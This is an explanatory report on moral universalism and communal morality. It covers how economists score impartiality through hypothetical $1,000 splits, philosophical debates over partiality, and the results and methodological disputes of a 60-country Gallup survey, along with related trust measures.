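# Moral universalism and communal morality across cultures and in language models

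## What universalism and communal morality mean

Moral universalism, as economists and psychologists use the term, is the degree to which a person gives strangers the same moral weight as members of their own groups, such as relatives, friends, neighbours, and people of the same religion or country. Communal morality, which many authors call particularism, is at the other end of the scale and holds that duties to family, friends and community rightly outweigh duties to strangers. Most people fall somewhere in between, and the typical position varies across societies. Researchers have studied these differences through surveys, experiments and texts, and have recently put the same questions to language models.

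Universalists apply one set of principles to everybody, while communal moralists recognise obligations that come with particular relationships, as the Harvard economist Benjamin Enke explains in Harvard Magazine's *Values and Voting Patterns* (2024). For example, a woman might have to divide $1,000 between her cousin and an equally well-off stranger from her own country, keeping none for herself. If she is a universalist, she gives each of them $500, because the cousin doesn't need the money more and being related to her doesn't make his needs more important. If she is a communal moralist, she gives her cousin more, possibly all of it. In her view, he has a claim on her that the stranger lacks, he would honour the same claim if their places were reversed, and it is wrong to treat family like strangers.

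*Moral Boundaries* (Enke, 2023) describes a dispute over a German soup kitchen. More than a million Syrian refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and demand at the country's soup kitchens rose far beyond their budgets. In 2018 the leader of one kitchen caused a national controversy by announcing that it would stop serving Syrian refugees and put Germans first because "these are our people." He had run the kitchen as a volunteer for 12 years, so selfishness is an unlikely explanation. He and his critics disagreed about whom he had a duty to help.

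### Whose welfare counts, and how much

Economists define universalism using altruism weights, which measure how much another person's welfare counts in someone's decisions. A full universalist puts the same weight on a stranger as on anyone in her in-group, the people she counts as her own. The weights can be small. If Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on her cousin and 0.4 on a stranger, while Ben puts 0.1 on each, Ben is the full universalist, but Ana gives a stranger's welfare four times as much weight as he does.

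In *Moral Universalism*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2021) define universalism as spreading a fixed amount of altruism evenly across socially close and distant people. They stress that universalists are neither more nor less moral than others. Enke describes altruism as a line that falls as social distance grows, where a flatter line means more universalism and a higher line means more generosity. He remarks that, all else equal, it is better to meet a universalist as a stranger and to have a particularist as a friend.

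The separation holds up reasonably well in practice. In a nationally representative survey of about 6,600 Americans, Enke and colleagues found that universalists gave less to local organisations and churches and more to national and global charities. Their total giving was at most slightly lower.

The fixed budget is a contestable assumption. If Ana came to care about strangers as much as she cares about her cousin, raising the stranger's weight from 0.4 to 0.8, she would become a full universalist without caring any less about the cousin. Dividing a fixed sum can't show this change, because any extra dollar for the stranger has to come from someone else's share. Graham et al. (2017) suggest that most people think both that they should care more for those close to them and that they should extend their concern as far as they can. On this view, people differ mainly in how they choose when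 the two conflict.

Universalism is easy to confuse with individualism. The individualism-collectivism scale that cultural economists use contrasts independent individuals with people embedded in groups. Enke points out that it may mix how evenly people spread their altruism with how altruistic they are overall, since individualists could be both more even-handed and less altruistic. A man who thinks everyone, including his cousin, should look after themselves is an individualist. A woman who leaves her village to spend her life treating malaria patients abroad may be one too, though she is far more altruistic.

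"Moral universalism" also has a different meaning in philosophy, where it often refers to the claim that some moral truths hold for everyone regardless of culture. That claim is about the status of morality and leaves open whom people should favour. Someone who believes that every human being owes more to their own parents than to strangers is a universalist in the philosophers' sense but a communal moralist in the sense used here. A relativist can act as a universalist in this report's sense, splitting the $1,000 evenly because that is the custom where she lives.

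There is decent evidence that how much a person favours in-groups is a general disposition. If people instead favoured quite different groups, one person her neighbours and another his co-religionists, a single number per person would mean little. Enke and colleagues gave each respondent 32 allocation tasks covering many kinds of in-group, half dividing money and half dividing points that stood for trust. Differences between respondents accounted for 31% of the variation in answers, and differences between in-groups for only 8%. People who favoured their extended family also tended to favour people of their own ethnicity. Together these leave most of the variation unexplained, and the respondents were all American.

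### From a split to a score

The division of money between cousin and stranger gives researchers a way to recover the weights. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, who used such divisions in their Global Universalism Survey of 60 countries, set out the algebra. Let a_G be the weight on the in-group member and a_S the weight on the stranger, and let x_G and x_S be the shares of the money that each receives. Assume logarithmic utility, so that each further dollar does a recipient less good, in inverse proportion to what they already have. The giver then chooses the shares to make

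a_G ln(x_G) + a_S ln(x_S)

as large as possible, subject to x_G + x_S = 1. At the best split, moving a dollar from one recipient to the other gains nothing, which requires a_G / x_G = a_S / x_S. Solving for the in-group member's share gives

x_G = a_G / (a_G + a_S).

If the giver puts twice as much weight on family as on strangers, the family member's share is 2 / (2 + 1), or two thirds. Out of $1,000, the family member gets $667 and the stranger gets $333. The universalism score is the percentage that goes to the more distant recipient, here 33. Equal weights give a score of 50, three times as much weight on family gives 25, and no weight on the stranger gives 0. The score does not measure generosity, because multiplying both weights by ten leaves it unchanged and the giver is not dividing their own money.

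A score of 50 means equal weights under any utility function with diminishing returns. Below 50, the score also depends on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If returns diminish faster, so that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of what the recipient has, the same two-to-one weights produce a split of about $586 to $414 and a score of 41. If returns barely diminish, even someone with a mild preference for family gives nearly everything to the cousin. So the score ranks people sensibly as long as they share roughly the same view of what money does for a recipient, but a score of 33 is not a direct measure of someone's moral weights.

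Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2026), in *How to properly measure moral universalism*, identify two other problems. First, a giver with equal weights would still give more to a poorer recipient, so the giver has to think of both recipients as equally well off. Enke and colleagues told their American respondents to assume equal incomes, but people with equal incomes are not equally well off when $50 buys far more in Ethiopia than in the United States. Second, the stranger may belong to the respondent's own group. About 70% of Americans are Christian, so when a Christian respondent divides money between a fellow Christian and a random American, the random American is probably Christian too. A respondent who weights Christians twice as heavily as others would put an average weight of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 on the random American. She would score 46 instead of 33, which makes her look almost impartial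 despite her preference for Christians. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne propose new wording to fix both problems, but leave open whether it would change past results.

Enke himself acknowledges a deeper problem. The framework depends on ordering people by social distance, but nobody has an independent measure of that distance. A cousin is obviously closer than a stranger, but researchers rely on intuition to decide whether a neighbour is closer than someone of the same ethnicity, or a compatriot closer than a foreigner who shares one's values.

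### The moral foundations, and whom they apply to

Psychologists studied the same divide through values instead of money. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004, originally sorted moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Moral Values and Voting*, Enke (2020) treats care and fairness as universalist, because a principle like "be fair" applies whoever is involved, and loyalty and authority as communal, because people owe them to particular groups and relationships. He leaves out purity as irrelevant to this distinction. Respondents rate how much it matters to them whether, for example, someone was cruel or betrayed their group. Enke adds their care and fairness scores and subtracts their loyalty and authority scores. Among about 4,000 Americans, the resulting score was essentially uncorrelated with a separate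 measure of altruism, and it predicted whether people preferred to give to United Way Worldwide or to their local firefighters. This is some evidence that the questionnaire and the money tasks measure related things.

Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, object to this reading because the questionnaire items mix values with target groups. One loyalty item concerns love of country, and a person who cares little about that might feel strongly about loyalty to a labour union. They rewrote the items so that the targets were liberals, conservatives or middle-class people, and gave them to 542 Americans. Liberals endorsed fairness much more than conservatives did when the people receiving it were liberals, but the gap disappeared when the recipients were conservatives. Fairness is supposed to be one of the impartial foundations,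 so endorsing it is weaker evidence of impartiality than it looks. Care did not shift in this way, and conservatives still scored higher on the communal foundations when the target was politically neutral, so part of the original pattern remains.

Another doubt concerns where the two-way grouping comes from. The label WEIRD, used throughout the field, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, the kind of society that most psychology has studied. Cappelen and colleagues apply it to 13 high-income Western countries in their sample. Atari, Haidt and colleagues, in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, think a yes-or-no category is a mistake and prefer to treat societies as more or less WEIRD, for example by their cultural distance from the United States.

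Atari and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire with data from 25 populations and split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match merit or contribution). In earlier work that they cite, American answers formed two separate clusters, care with fairness and loyalty with authority and purity, while Iranian answers formed one dense network. They conclude that the separation appears to be a WEIRD phenomenon. If they are right, subtracting loyalty from care makes sense for Americans, but for Iranians it may subtract one part of a single outlook from another.

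### The argument over partiality

These measurements don't settle which outlook is correct, a question philosophers have argued about for well over two thousand years. In China in the fifth century BCE, Mozi taught impartial care, the doctrine that people should care for others' families as they do for their own. He imagined a man leaving on a dangerous journey who must entrust his parents, wife and children to one of two friends. One friend accepts this doctrine and the other thinks it absurd. Mozi argued that anyone would choose the first friend, even a man who scoffs at impartiality, and that the scoffer's choice would therefore contradict what he says.

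The argument is clever but flawed. The traveller wants an impartial friend because he is partial to his own family, and he might well prefer a friend who is partial to him. Mencius, the Confucian who took up the quarrel in the following century, raised a different objection. He asked a follower of Mozi whether anyone really believes that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's child. For Mencius, concern for others has a single root in the family, and people learn to care about other people's elders and children by extending what they already feel for their own. On this account, graded love is the source of concern for strangers, and making love equal for everyone would remove that source.

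Peter Singer has contributed most to the modern case for impartiality. In a 1972 essay, he imagined walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Everybody agrees that one must wade in, even though it will ruin one's clothes. Singer's principle is that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, and he saw no reason why the child's distance should matter. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he explained how concern widens. He argued that once people have to justify their conduct to others, "because he's mine" carries no weight with anyone outside the group, and that the same reasoning that extends their concern beyond the family gives them no natural reason to stop at the tribe or the nation.

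Someone who reasons like this can still let parents favour their own children, on the ground that children generally do better that way. Bernard Williams objected to this kind of justification. He considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man stops to work out that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many." His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife. Williams argued that a morality that demands impartiality everywhere cuts people off from the attachments that give them reason to go on living.

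Samuel Scheffler defended the same side more systematically. He argued that valuing a friendship for its own sake means treating the friend's needs as making special claims on you, so a person who recognises no such claims doesn't value the friendship. He also recognised that special duties give extra help to people who already have friends and relations, sometimes at the expense of those who have neither, and he held that the demands of justice limit these duties.

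The two principles can be hard to reconcile, as in a puzzle from the physicist Paul Dirac that Svozil (2026) reconstructs in *Dirac's Dilemma of the Economy of Inheritance*. It is good for parents to make sacrifices for their children's prospects, and justice requires that all children have an equal chance. But if the sacrifices work, the chances are unequal, and if the state made the chances equal, the sacrifices would give the children no advantage. Svozil reports that the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift try to separate the advantages parents may give from those that are harder to defend. They defend reading to one's children and spending time with them as part of what makes family life valuable, and they find elite private schooling and large untaxed inheritances much harder to justify.

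Some positions fall between universal and local concern. John Rawls, as Cappelen and colleagues summarise him, held that cooperating under fair institutions creates obligations to compatriots that people do not have to foreigners. Other thinkers question the idea that individuals exist first and then decide how far to extend their concern. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in much African thought a human being becomes a person by degrees, through taking part in a community and meeting its obligations. On this view, duties to kin and community come before any decision about how to distribute concern, because people become moral agents capable of making that decision by fulfilling those duties.

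The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye found this too strong. He argued that community shapes people only in part, and that they have a moral worth no community gives them. He also pointed out that the Akan people of Ghana have maxims that treat all of humanity as one family, along with many duties to actual relatives. An Akan elder who lived by both might well give his cousin $800 of the $1,000, but he would reject the idea that the stranger counted for less as a human being.

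## A survey of 60 countries: how it measured universalism and what it found

The philosophical dispute doesn't settle how many people hold each view or where they live. This was long unknown because almost all careful measurements came from rich Western countries or small groups of volunteers. Between September 2020 and February 2021, Cappelen and colleagues had the polling company Gallup ask people in 60 countries the $1,000 division question as part of its World Poll. Their Global Universalism Survey has usable answers from 63,788 people, and the 60 countries contain 85% of the world's population. The sample includes 13 rich Western countries, eight rich countries classified as non-Western (Japan, South Korea, Israel, Chile and four in central and eastern Europe), and 39 low- or middle-income countries.

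### The questions

Gallup reached most people by telephone, dialling numbers at random, and sent interviewers to people's homes in India and Pakistan. The interviewer opened with "Suppose you have earned $1,000, but you have to give away the money" and explained that the respondent had to divide all of it between two other people with the same standard of living. The interviewer then asked, for example, how much the respondent would give to a family member if the rest went to a random stranger from their country. After each answer, the interviewer read the split back and asked whether it was right.

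The five versions of this question differed only in the in-group member, who was someone in the respondent's family, a friend, a neighbour, a person with the same religious beliefs, or a person of the same ethnic background. Each respondent answered a random two of the five. Everyone then divided the same sum between a random stranger from their own country and a random stranger from anywhere in the world. A stranger from the respondent's own country is therefore the outsider in the domestic questions and the insider in the last one, because the researchers care only about which of the two recipients is closer.

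Because $1,000 is a much larger sum in Dhaka than in Oslo, the researchers scaled the amount for each country. According to the November 2022 working paper by Cappelen, Enke and colleagues, they multiplied $1,000 by the country's income per head as a fraction of America's, adjusted for prices, then converted the result into local currency and rounded it down. Norwegians divided 10,000 kroner, Indians 9,000 rupees, Ecuadorians $200 and Zimbabweans $50.

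The answers yield three scores. Domestic universalism is the average percentage that goes to the stranger in the two questions about in-groups at home. Foreign universalism is the percentage that goes to the stranger from anywhere in the world. Composite universalism is the average of these two scores. Suppose a Kenyan woman gives 70% to a friend, 60% to a person of her own religion, and 80% to a fellow Kenyan. Her domestic score is the average of 30 and 40, which is 35. Her foreign score is 20, so her composite score is 27.5. The composite gives the single foreign question as much weight as the two domestic questions together, a convention the theory does not require.

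The random draw of questions also affects individual scores. On average, people gave about 22% more to a family member than to someone of their own religion, so a respondent who drew family and friends will usually score lower than an identical respondent who drew religion and ethnicity. These differences cancel out in a country's average, but they make comparisons between individuals less reliable.

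### Whether people think favouritism is right

Someone who gives her cousin $800 may believe this is right, or she may believe she ought to split the money evenly but favour her cousin out of fondness. To tell these cases apart, Cappelen and colleagues randomly gave half of the respondents a plain wording and the other half a version that began "If you were to do what you think is morally right". The closer recipient got 63.4% of the money on average under the plain wording and only 0.6 percentage points less under the moral wording. If people commonly regarded favouritism as a weakness, the moral wording should have moved the average much closer to 50%. Most people who favour those closer to them therefore seem to think it is right to do so.

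Beliefs about merit could also explain why people give more to a friend than to a stranger. They may know that the friend is a decent person and not know what the stranger is like. So the interviewers told half of the moral group to assume that the two recipients were "equally good people". This made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

In the June 2022 version of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues concluded from this experiment that the vast majority of the variation in answers worldwide reflects disagreement about what is morally right. They calculated that moral views account for about 70% of the gaps between older and younger people and between men and women. Under the plain wording, people above the median age of their country gave the more distant recipient 2.3 points less than younger people did. Under the moral wording they gave 1.55 points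 less, so about two thirds of the gap remained when everyone was trying to do the right thing. The researchers also reported that the country averages under the two wordings correlate at 0.96. In the article published in 2025, they made the weaker claim that moral considerations are the primary reason for favouritism but not the only one.

The modest version is easier to defend. The questions are hypothetical, so people lose nothing by their answers, and they may well take the plain wording to be about what they ought to do. The two wordings would then mean nearly the same thing, and matching answers would be unsurprising. A man who would in practice give his brother the whole sum might say 60% both times. The experiment does rule out that people openly report favouritism that they also openly regard as wrong.

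### Real money, donations and help for strangers

All of these choices are hypothetical, and people might act differently with real money. Enke and colleagues tested this in the United States before the global survey. They recruited 273 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them divide $100 twice, a week apart. One round was hypothetical. In the other, the researchers promised to carry out the choices of 2.5% of the participants. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.50 after a correction for random error. Another 79 people did the real-money version twice, also a week apart, and the correlation between their rounds was 0.45. A hypothetical choice therefore predicted a real one about as well as one real choice predicted another.

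If people's real choices change this much in a week, a single person's score is a rough measurement. The test also left out the relationships that matter most. To keep the payments manageable, the researchers used only recipients who shared the participant's hobby, age, race, politics or religion, so nobody divided real money between a relative and a stranger. All the participants were in the United States. Cappelen and colleagues also rely on a 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, which found that people favour their own group in cooperation experiments to the same extent whether the stakes are real or hypothetical.

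The larger American survey gives some evidence that the scores are related to behaviour. For each extra dollar out of $100 that a respondent gave to strangers in the tasks, donations to the local church were 4.9% lower and donations to global charities 0.9% higher. Universalists were also less inclined to keep their investments in American companies, and more inclined to advise a child to attend a slightly better college far from home. The link with college advice is real but tiny, since giving ten more dollars to strangers went with a change of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents reported all of this themselves, and they might have adjusted their reports to fit the answers they had just given. One tenth of the sample therefore described their behaviour before seeing any money task, and the results were almost the same.

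To test whether equal splits simply reflect a general taste for equality, Enke and colleagues asked their respondents to divide money between two unknown Americans, under rules that made the total smaller the more equally they divided it. Nearly 70% still chose equal shares. When one of the recipients belonged to the respondent's own group, only 27% of the decisions were equal splits, even though splitting equally did not reduce the total. So most people like equal shares, but they set that preference aside when a cousin or a neighbour is involved. Across individuals, aversion to inequality was almost uncorrelated with the universalism score (0.07).

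For the other countries, the main check comes from the World Poll itself, in which Gallup asks people whether they have helped a stranger in the past month. Cappelen and colleagues found that a rise in the composite score from 0 (pure favouritism) to 50 (pure impartiality) is associated with a rise of 6 percentage points in the share of people who had helped. This link is about equally strong in richer and poorer countries. Across countries, the average score and the share of helpers correlate at 0.36. The weak individual link is unsurprising, because helping strangers also depends on how generous people are, which the score deliberately leaves out, and on how often they meet a stranger who needs help.

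### The answers that looked reversed

In 11% of the decisions, respondents gave more to the more distant person than to the closer one. A few people may want to do this. Cappelen and colleagues found that, among respondents who gave the stranger half or less, those who gave more were also more likely to have helped a stranger, as one would expect. But among those who gave more than half, the relationship was strongly reversed. In this respect, people who gave the stranger everything behaved as if they had meant to give it all to their family.

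Cappelen, Enke and colleagues found other signs of a mix-up. Among respondents who gave at least half to the in-group, younger people were more universalist than older people, but among the rest they were less so. Respondents who always gave more to the stranger were a little older, poorer and less educated. They were also heavily concentrated in a few of Gallup's sampling units, which in telephone surveys are mostly the customers of particular phone companies. This concentration would occur if a few interviewers wrote the number in the wrong place, or if the interview language didn't suit the respondents.

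The researchers reversed such answers only for respondents who gave the more distant person at least half in every question and more than half in at least half of the questions. This rule changed the answers of 4,328 people, or 6.8% of the sample. The most common pattern in this group was to give everything to the more distant recipient every time, and the correction moved those respondents' scores from 100 to 0.

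Reversing these answers was a drastic step, and the researchers had not planned it before they saw the data. It also makes the check against helping partly circular, because they used the question about helping strangers to justify the reversals, which then strengthened the link with helping strangers. However, the link also holds among the large majority who gave the stranger half or less, whose answers were not changed. The researchers got very similar results when they repeated their analyses on the uncorrected answers, except that one test of whether living under democracy makes people more universalist lost its statistical significance. Results were also nearly identical when they instead dropped the suspicious respondents, along with an equal number of people from the same countries with mirror-image scores. It is still puzzling that so many mistakes would have remained, because the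 interviewers read every split back to the respondent, which should have caught a good many of them.

### Prices, living standards and overlapping groups

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne object that money buys more in poor countries. This applies to only one of the six questions, the choice between a compatriot and a foreigner, because in the other five both recipients live in the same country. For that question, though, the objection could be serious. Suppose that a dollar buys three times as much abroad as in the United States. An American who favors neither recipient and wants both to gain the same amount of goods will give $75 out of $100 to her compatriot. Her score of 25 is the same as that of someone who gives compatriots three times as much weight as foreigners.

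The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Another impartial American may want the money to do as much good as possible, so she will send more of it where it buys more. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne consider only the first kind of giver.

Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne criticized the American survey's instruction about equal incomes. Interviewers in the global survey spoke instead of the same standard of living, which is very close to the wording that Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne recommend. They would add that the sum is in real purchasing power and that the recipients have a similar social standing in their own countries. The second addition matters because an income of $20,000 a year is near the bottom in the United States and near the top in Uganda, so a respondent who pictures both recipients on that income may feel sorry for the American and not for the Ugandan.

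In the global survey, the researchers adjusted the total to each country's income but not to what the money would buy abroad, so €400 from a German respondent still goes further in Ethiopia than in Germany. They also asked respondents to imagine a foreigner who lived as well as they did, which may bias the scores. A German may then think of a Dane rather than an Ethiopian, which would make the foreigner seem closer and the German's universalism score too high.

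The survey's results allow a rough test of whether price differences between countries affected answers much. If respondents were evening out purchasing power, people in rich, expensive countries would give more to compatriots and people in poor, cheap countries would give more to foreigners, so foreign universalism would fall as national income rises. But the two are uncorrelated (−0.01). Domestic universalism, which international price differences cannot affect, does fall with national income (−0.43). Prices therefore do not explain why richer countries have somewhat lower overall scores, though they could still hide a real difference, for instance if people in rich countries are more open to foreigners and the price effect happens to cancel this out.

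The American data also suggest that perceived need does not drive the answers. Rich people tend to have rich relatives and neighbours, so if they were responding to need, they should give more to the stranger, but Enke and colleagues found that they gave less. The recipients' wealth is irrelevant when people divide points for trust instead of money, yet scores from the two versions correlate at 0.82 after correction for random error.

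Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne's other objection, that the stranger may belong to the respondent's own group, fully applies to the global survey, because the stranger there can be anyone from the country. This probably explains part of why people favour family, friends and neighbours far more than people of their own religion or ethnicity. It would also fit the fairly strong preference for compatriots over foreigners, since a random human being is rarely a compatriot.

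China and India are exceptions, because each has more than one sixth of the world's people. The overlap should push their foreign scores up towards 50, but both still rank at the bottom, so their preference for compatriots is probably stronger than it looks.

### How the countries compare

The average composite score across the sample is 37. Cappelen and colleagues found the lowest averages, about 26, in China, India and Israel, and the highest, 46, in Ethiopia. Universalism is relatively high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and to some extent in Western Europe and the countries that Western Europeans settled. It is lower in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe.

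The regional summary has many exceptions. Uganda is fifth from the bottom, while neighbouring Kenya is sixteenth from the top. Algeria is fourth from the bottom and Morocco sixth from the top, although the two neighbours share a religion and much else. The United States is nineteenth from the top, a little below Iraq, and Germany is nineteenth from the bottom. Small differences in rank mean little because most countries have only about 1,000 respondents, but the gap between Morocco and Algeria is large.

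The formula from the previous section, which assumes logarithmic utility, converts these averages into altruism weights. For a score of *s*, the weight on the closer person is (100 − *s*) / *s* times the weight on the more distant one. A typical Chinese or Indian respondent, with a score of 26, therefore appears to count the closer person nearly three times as heavily (74 / 26). The ratio is about 1.2 for Ethiopia's score of 46 and 1.7 for the overall average of 37.

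These ratios are based on averages and may not describe any individual. If one person always splits the money evenly and another gives everything to family, their average score is 25, which implies a weight of three to one that neither of them holds. In the survey, about 27% of respondents split the money evenly on average, 6% gave everything to the closer person, and 60% gave that person more but not all of it. Without the 27% who split evenly, the average is about 32, or a weight of slightly more than two to one. The overall average of 37 therefore combines a large minority of impartial people with a majority who, on average, favor those closer to them by more than the ratio of 1.7.

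The data from some countries have problems. Cappelen, Enke and colleagues report that nearly half of respondents in Vietnam left at least one question about money unanswered. In China, local restrictions kept interviewers from asking about ethnicity, so they asked a different allocation question instead. People favour their ethnic group less than their friends or family, so the substitution may have lowered China's score a little. In Ethiopia, a largely rural country, 61% of those who answered said they lived in a large city, and 34% had the equivalent of a college degree. Gallup reweights its samples by age and sex, and by education or social status where it has reliable figures, but this probably does not remove the whole distortion. In poorer countries, however, city dwellers and graduates are on average slightly *less* universalist than others. Having too many of them in the sample should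 have lowered Ethiopia's score, so it does not explain why Ethiopia ranked first.

A country's position also depends on whether the question is about strangers at home or foreigners. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East are more even-handed between their own groups and strangers at home than between compatriots and foreigners, while the opposite is true of Western Europeans. Across countries, the domestic and foreign scores have a correlation of only 0.48.

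Although scores in Ethiopia and China are far apart, differences between countries account for only 8.4% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest is between people in the same country. The true share is probably higher, because some of the apparent variation between people is noise from short, hurried interviews. If half of the variation within countries were noise, the country would account for about 15% of what remained. Even then, where someone lives would be a fairly weak predictor of how they would divide the money.

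The authors were most surprised that richer countries are, if anything, slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24, p = 0.07). Cultural psychologists, above all Joseph Henrich, have argued that people in rich Western countries are unusually impartial. Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States rank above the middle, but so do many countries that this theory would place well below them. African countries with high scores account for part, but not all, of the negative correlation. Controlling for income reveals that universalism is lower in societies with tight kinship or a history of irrigation farming, higher in more Christian and more democratic ones, and closely linked to trust in outsiders.

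### Age, sex, education, cities and religion

Before they saw the data, Cappelen and colleagues registered predictions about who would be more universalist, based on earlier results from the West. They expected higher scores among the young, women, graduates, city dwellers, people with lower incomes and people without a religion. The predictions about age and sex held nearly everywhere. People above the median age of their country gave the more distant recipient 1.9 points less than younger people did, and men gave 2.1 points less than women did. Several of the other predictions failed outside the rich West. The table shows the differences in composite score in each group of countries.

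| Difference in score for people who are… | Rich Western countries | Other rich countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| above their country's median age | −2.4 | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| men | −1.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| in the top 40% of incomes | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| college graduates | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| living in a large city | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| members of a religion | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

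In the West, people with a degree are slightly more universalist than people without one. In the low- and middle-income countries they are less universalist, and the gap is twice as large. The association between city living and universalism also reverses between these two groups. Religion is clearly associated with universalism only in the West, since the differences in the other two columns are too small to distinguish from zero.

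The reversal on education does not fit easily with a popular account of Western politics, in which universities make people more impartial and thereby push graduates to the left. If education simply had that effect, it should have it in Senegal or Mexico too. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that Western education may differ from education elsewhere, or that different kinds of people may go to university in different countries. In some places, for example, relatives may pool their money to send a child to college, and the graduate then owes them something. A one-time survey cannot show which explanation is right.

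All of these differences are small. The score is 4.7 points lower at age 80 than at age 20, which is less than a quarter of the gap between China and Ethiopia. The survey also cannot show whether people become more communal as they grow older or whether each generation is more universalist than the one before. In the first case societies will stay roughly as they are, and in the second they will slowly change.

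In the American survey, Enke and colleagues also looked at people's social lives. Communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel have long argued that universalism leaves people isolated, because someone who spreads their concern evenly has less of it for those nearby. Consistent with this, universalists reported having fewer friends and acquaintances, spending less time with their friends, and feeling lonelier. But loneliness may come first, since someone with few friends has fewer people to favour and may find it easier to treat everyone alike.

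### Universalism and politics

Each respondent in the global survey also gave their opinion on two of six political statements, for instance that the government should reduce the gap between rich and poor, or that there are too many immigrants in the country. Cappelen and colleagues expected universalists to lean left, reasoning that national redistribution, open immigration and action on the global environment mostly benefit strangers, while a strong military protects "us" from "them". Across the whole sample, universalists did lean left on five of the six statements. The exception was immigration into the respondent's own neighbourhood, where the link with the composite score was too weak to distinguish from zero, perhaps because people may welcome immigrants in principle and still not want them next door.

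A rise from 0 to 50 in the score goes with a rise of 0.06 to 0.17 points in support on a four-point scale. This is modest, but it is often as large as the difference a college degree makes, and much larger than the difference between the poorest and richest fifths of the population. Support for reducing inequality at home goes with domestic universalism and has no link with foreign universalism, while support for helping the world's poor ahead of the country's own poor goes mainly with foreign universalism. A general wish to sound kind would not easily explain why each score predicts opinions in its own area.

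There is more detailed evidence for rich Western countries. In *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology*, Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann (2022) ask why people who want more spending on welfare usually also want more on the environment and foreign aid, and less on the police and the army, when these views have no logical connection. They surveyed about 11,000 people in Australia, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, and asked how much their governments should spend in eight areas. In every country, views on welfare, health care, affirmative action, the environment and foreign aid formed one cluster, and views on the military, the police and border control formed another.

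Universalists favoured the first cluster and communal moralists the second, again in every country. Desired spending differed between people who scored 0 and people who chose equal splits by 10% to 80% of a standard deviation, depending on the area. The correlations between people's opinions would be an estimated 25% weaker if everybody were equally universalist, but removing differences in income, wealth or education would not change them. In his later review, Enke concludes that universalism explains left-wing views and voting considerably better than traditional economic variables do.

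The clusters could still reflect party loyalty rather than morals. People may pick a party for some other reason, learn its positions and then answer the money questions to match. Enke and colleagues tested this by varying the policies. They asked about local taxes that fund welfare across the whole country, and about local taxes that fund welfare only in the community that raised them. Right-wing respondents supported the national version less than left-wing respondents did, but supported the local version equally. The same pattern appeared for environmental policy when the aim was to protect local forests and rivers rather than the global climate. People repeating a party line against redistribution should have rejected both versions of the welfare policy. Parties may still have some influence, but the result is good evidence that many conservatives object to how distant the beneficiaries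 are rather than to the spending.

This pattern is weaker outside the West. In the global survey, raising the score from 0 to 50 increases support for reducing inequality by about 0.23 points in the rich Western countries, 0.09 in the other rich countries and 0.03 in the low- and middle-income countries, where the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Cappelen and colleagues argue that poor measurement in poorer countries is unlikely to explain the difference, because the score is linked to age, sex and helping strangers about as strongly there as elsewhere. They think that people outside the West may form their political opinions on other grounds, or that Western politicians may talk more about the conflict between universal and local loyalties.

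## Trust, games and moral judgments: do other measures agree?

If the 60-country survey picked up a real difference between societies, that difference should also appear in measures other than how people split a hypothetical $1,000. Researchers have surveyed people about whom they trust, had them play games with foreigners, handed in thousands of lost wallets, and asked how bad it is to neglect a cousin. Some of the results match the money splits well, but others contradict them on whether people in rich Western countries are unusually impartial.

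### Whom people trust

For decades, researchers compared trust between countries with a single question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one has to be very careful with them. Delhey and Newton (2004) compared general trust in 60 countries and found it highest in those that are rich, equal, well governed, ethnically homogeneous and historically Protestant. The Nordic countries fit this description best. But respondents decide for themselves who "most people" are, so a villager who pictures the 300 people she knows and a Londoner who pictures a crowded train may both say yes and mean different things.

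Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, estimated how wide a circle respondents have in mind. They used data from 51 countries in the World Values Survey, which had begun to ask separately about trust in three in-groups (family, neighbours and people one knows personally) and three out-groups (people one meets for the first time, people of another religion and foreigners). They then checked how answers to these questions related to answers to the old one. "Most people" has a wide meaning in a country if those who say yes to the old question are mainly those who trust foreigners and new acquaintances, and a narrow meaning if they are mainly those who trust their neighbours.

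In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mostly meant out-groups, so the old question about trusting "most people" is a reasonable measure of trust in strangers. But the radius of trust was considerably narrower in countries with a Confucian heritage and wider in wealthy countries. Adjusting for the radius lowered South Korea by 18 places in the trust rankings and Thailand by 17, and raised Argentina, Poland and Slovenia the most, according to Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014).

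Researchers have since settled on a simpler index, average trust in the three in-groups minus average trust in the three out-groups. A larger number means a narrower radius. Like the universalism score, the index does not depend on the overall level. On a scale from 1 (no trust) to 4 (complete trust), a man who rates the in-groups 4, 3 and 3 and every out-group 2 has a gap of 1.33. A woman who rates every group one point lower than he does has the same gap.

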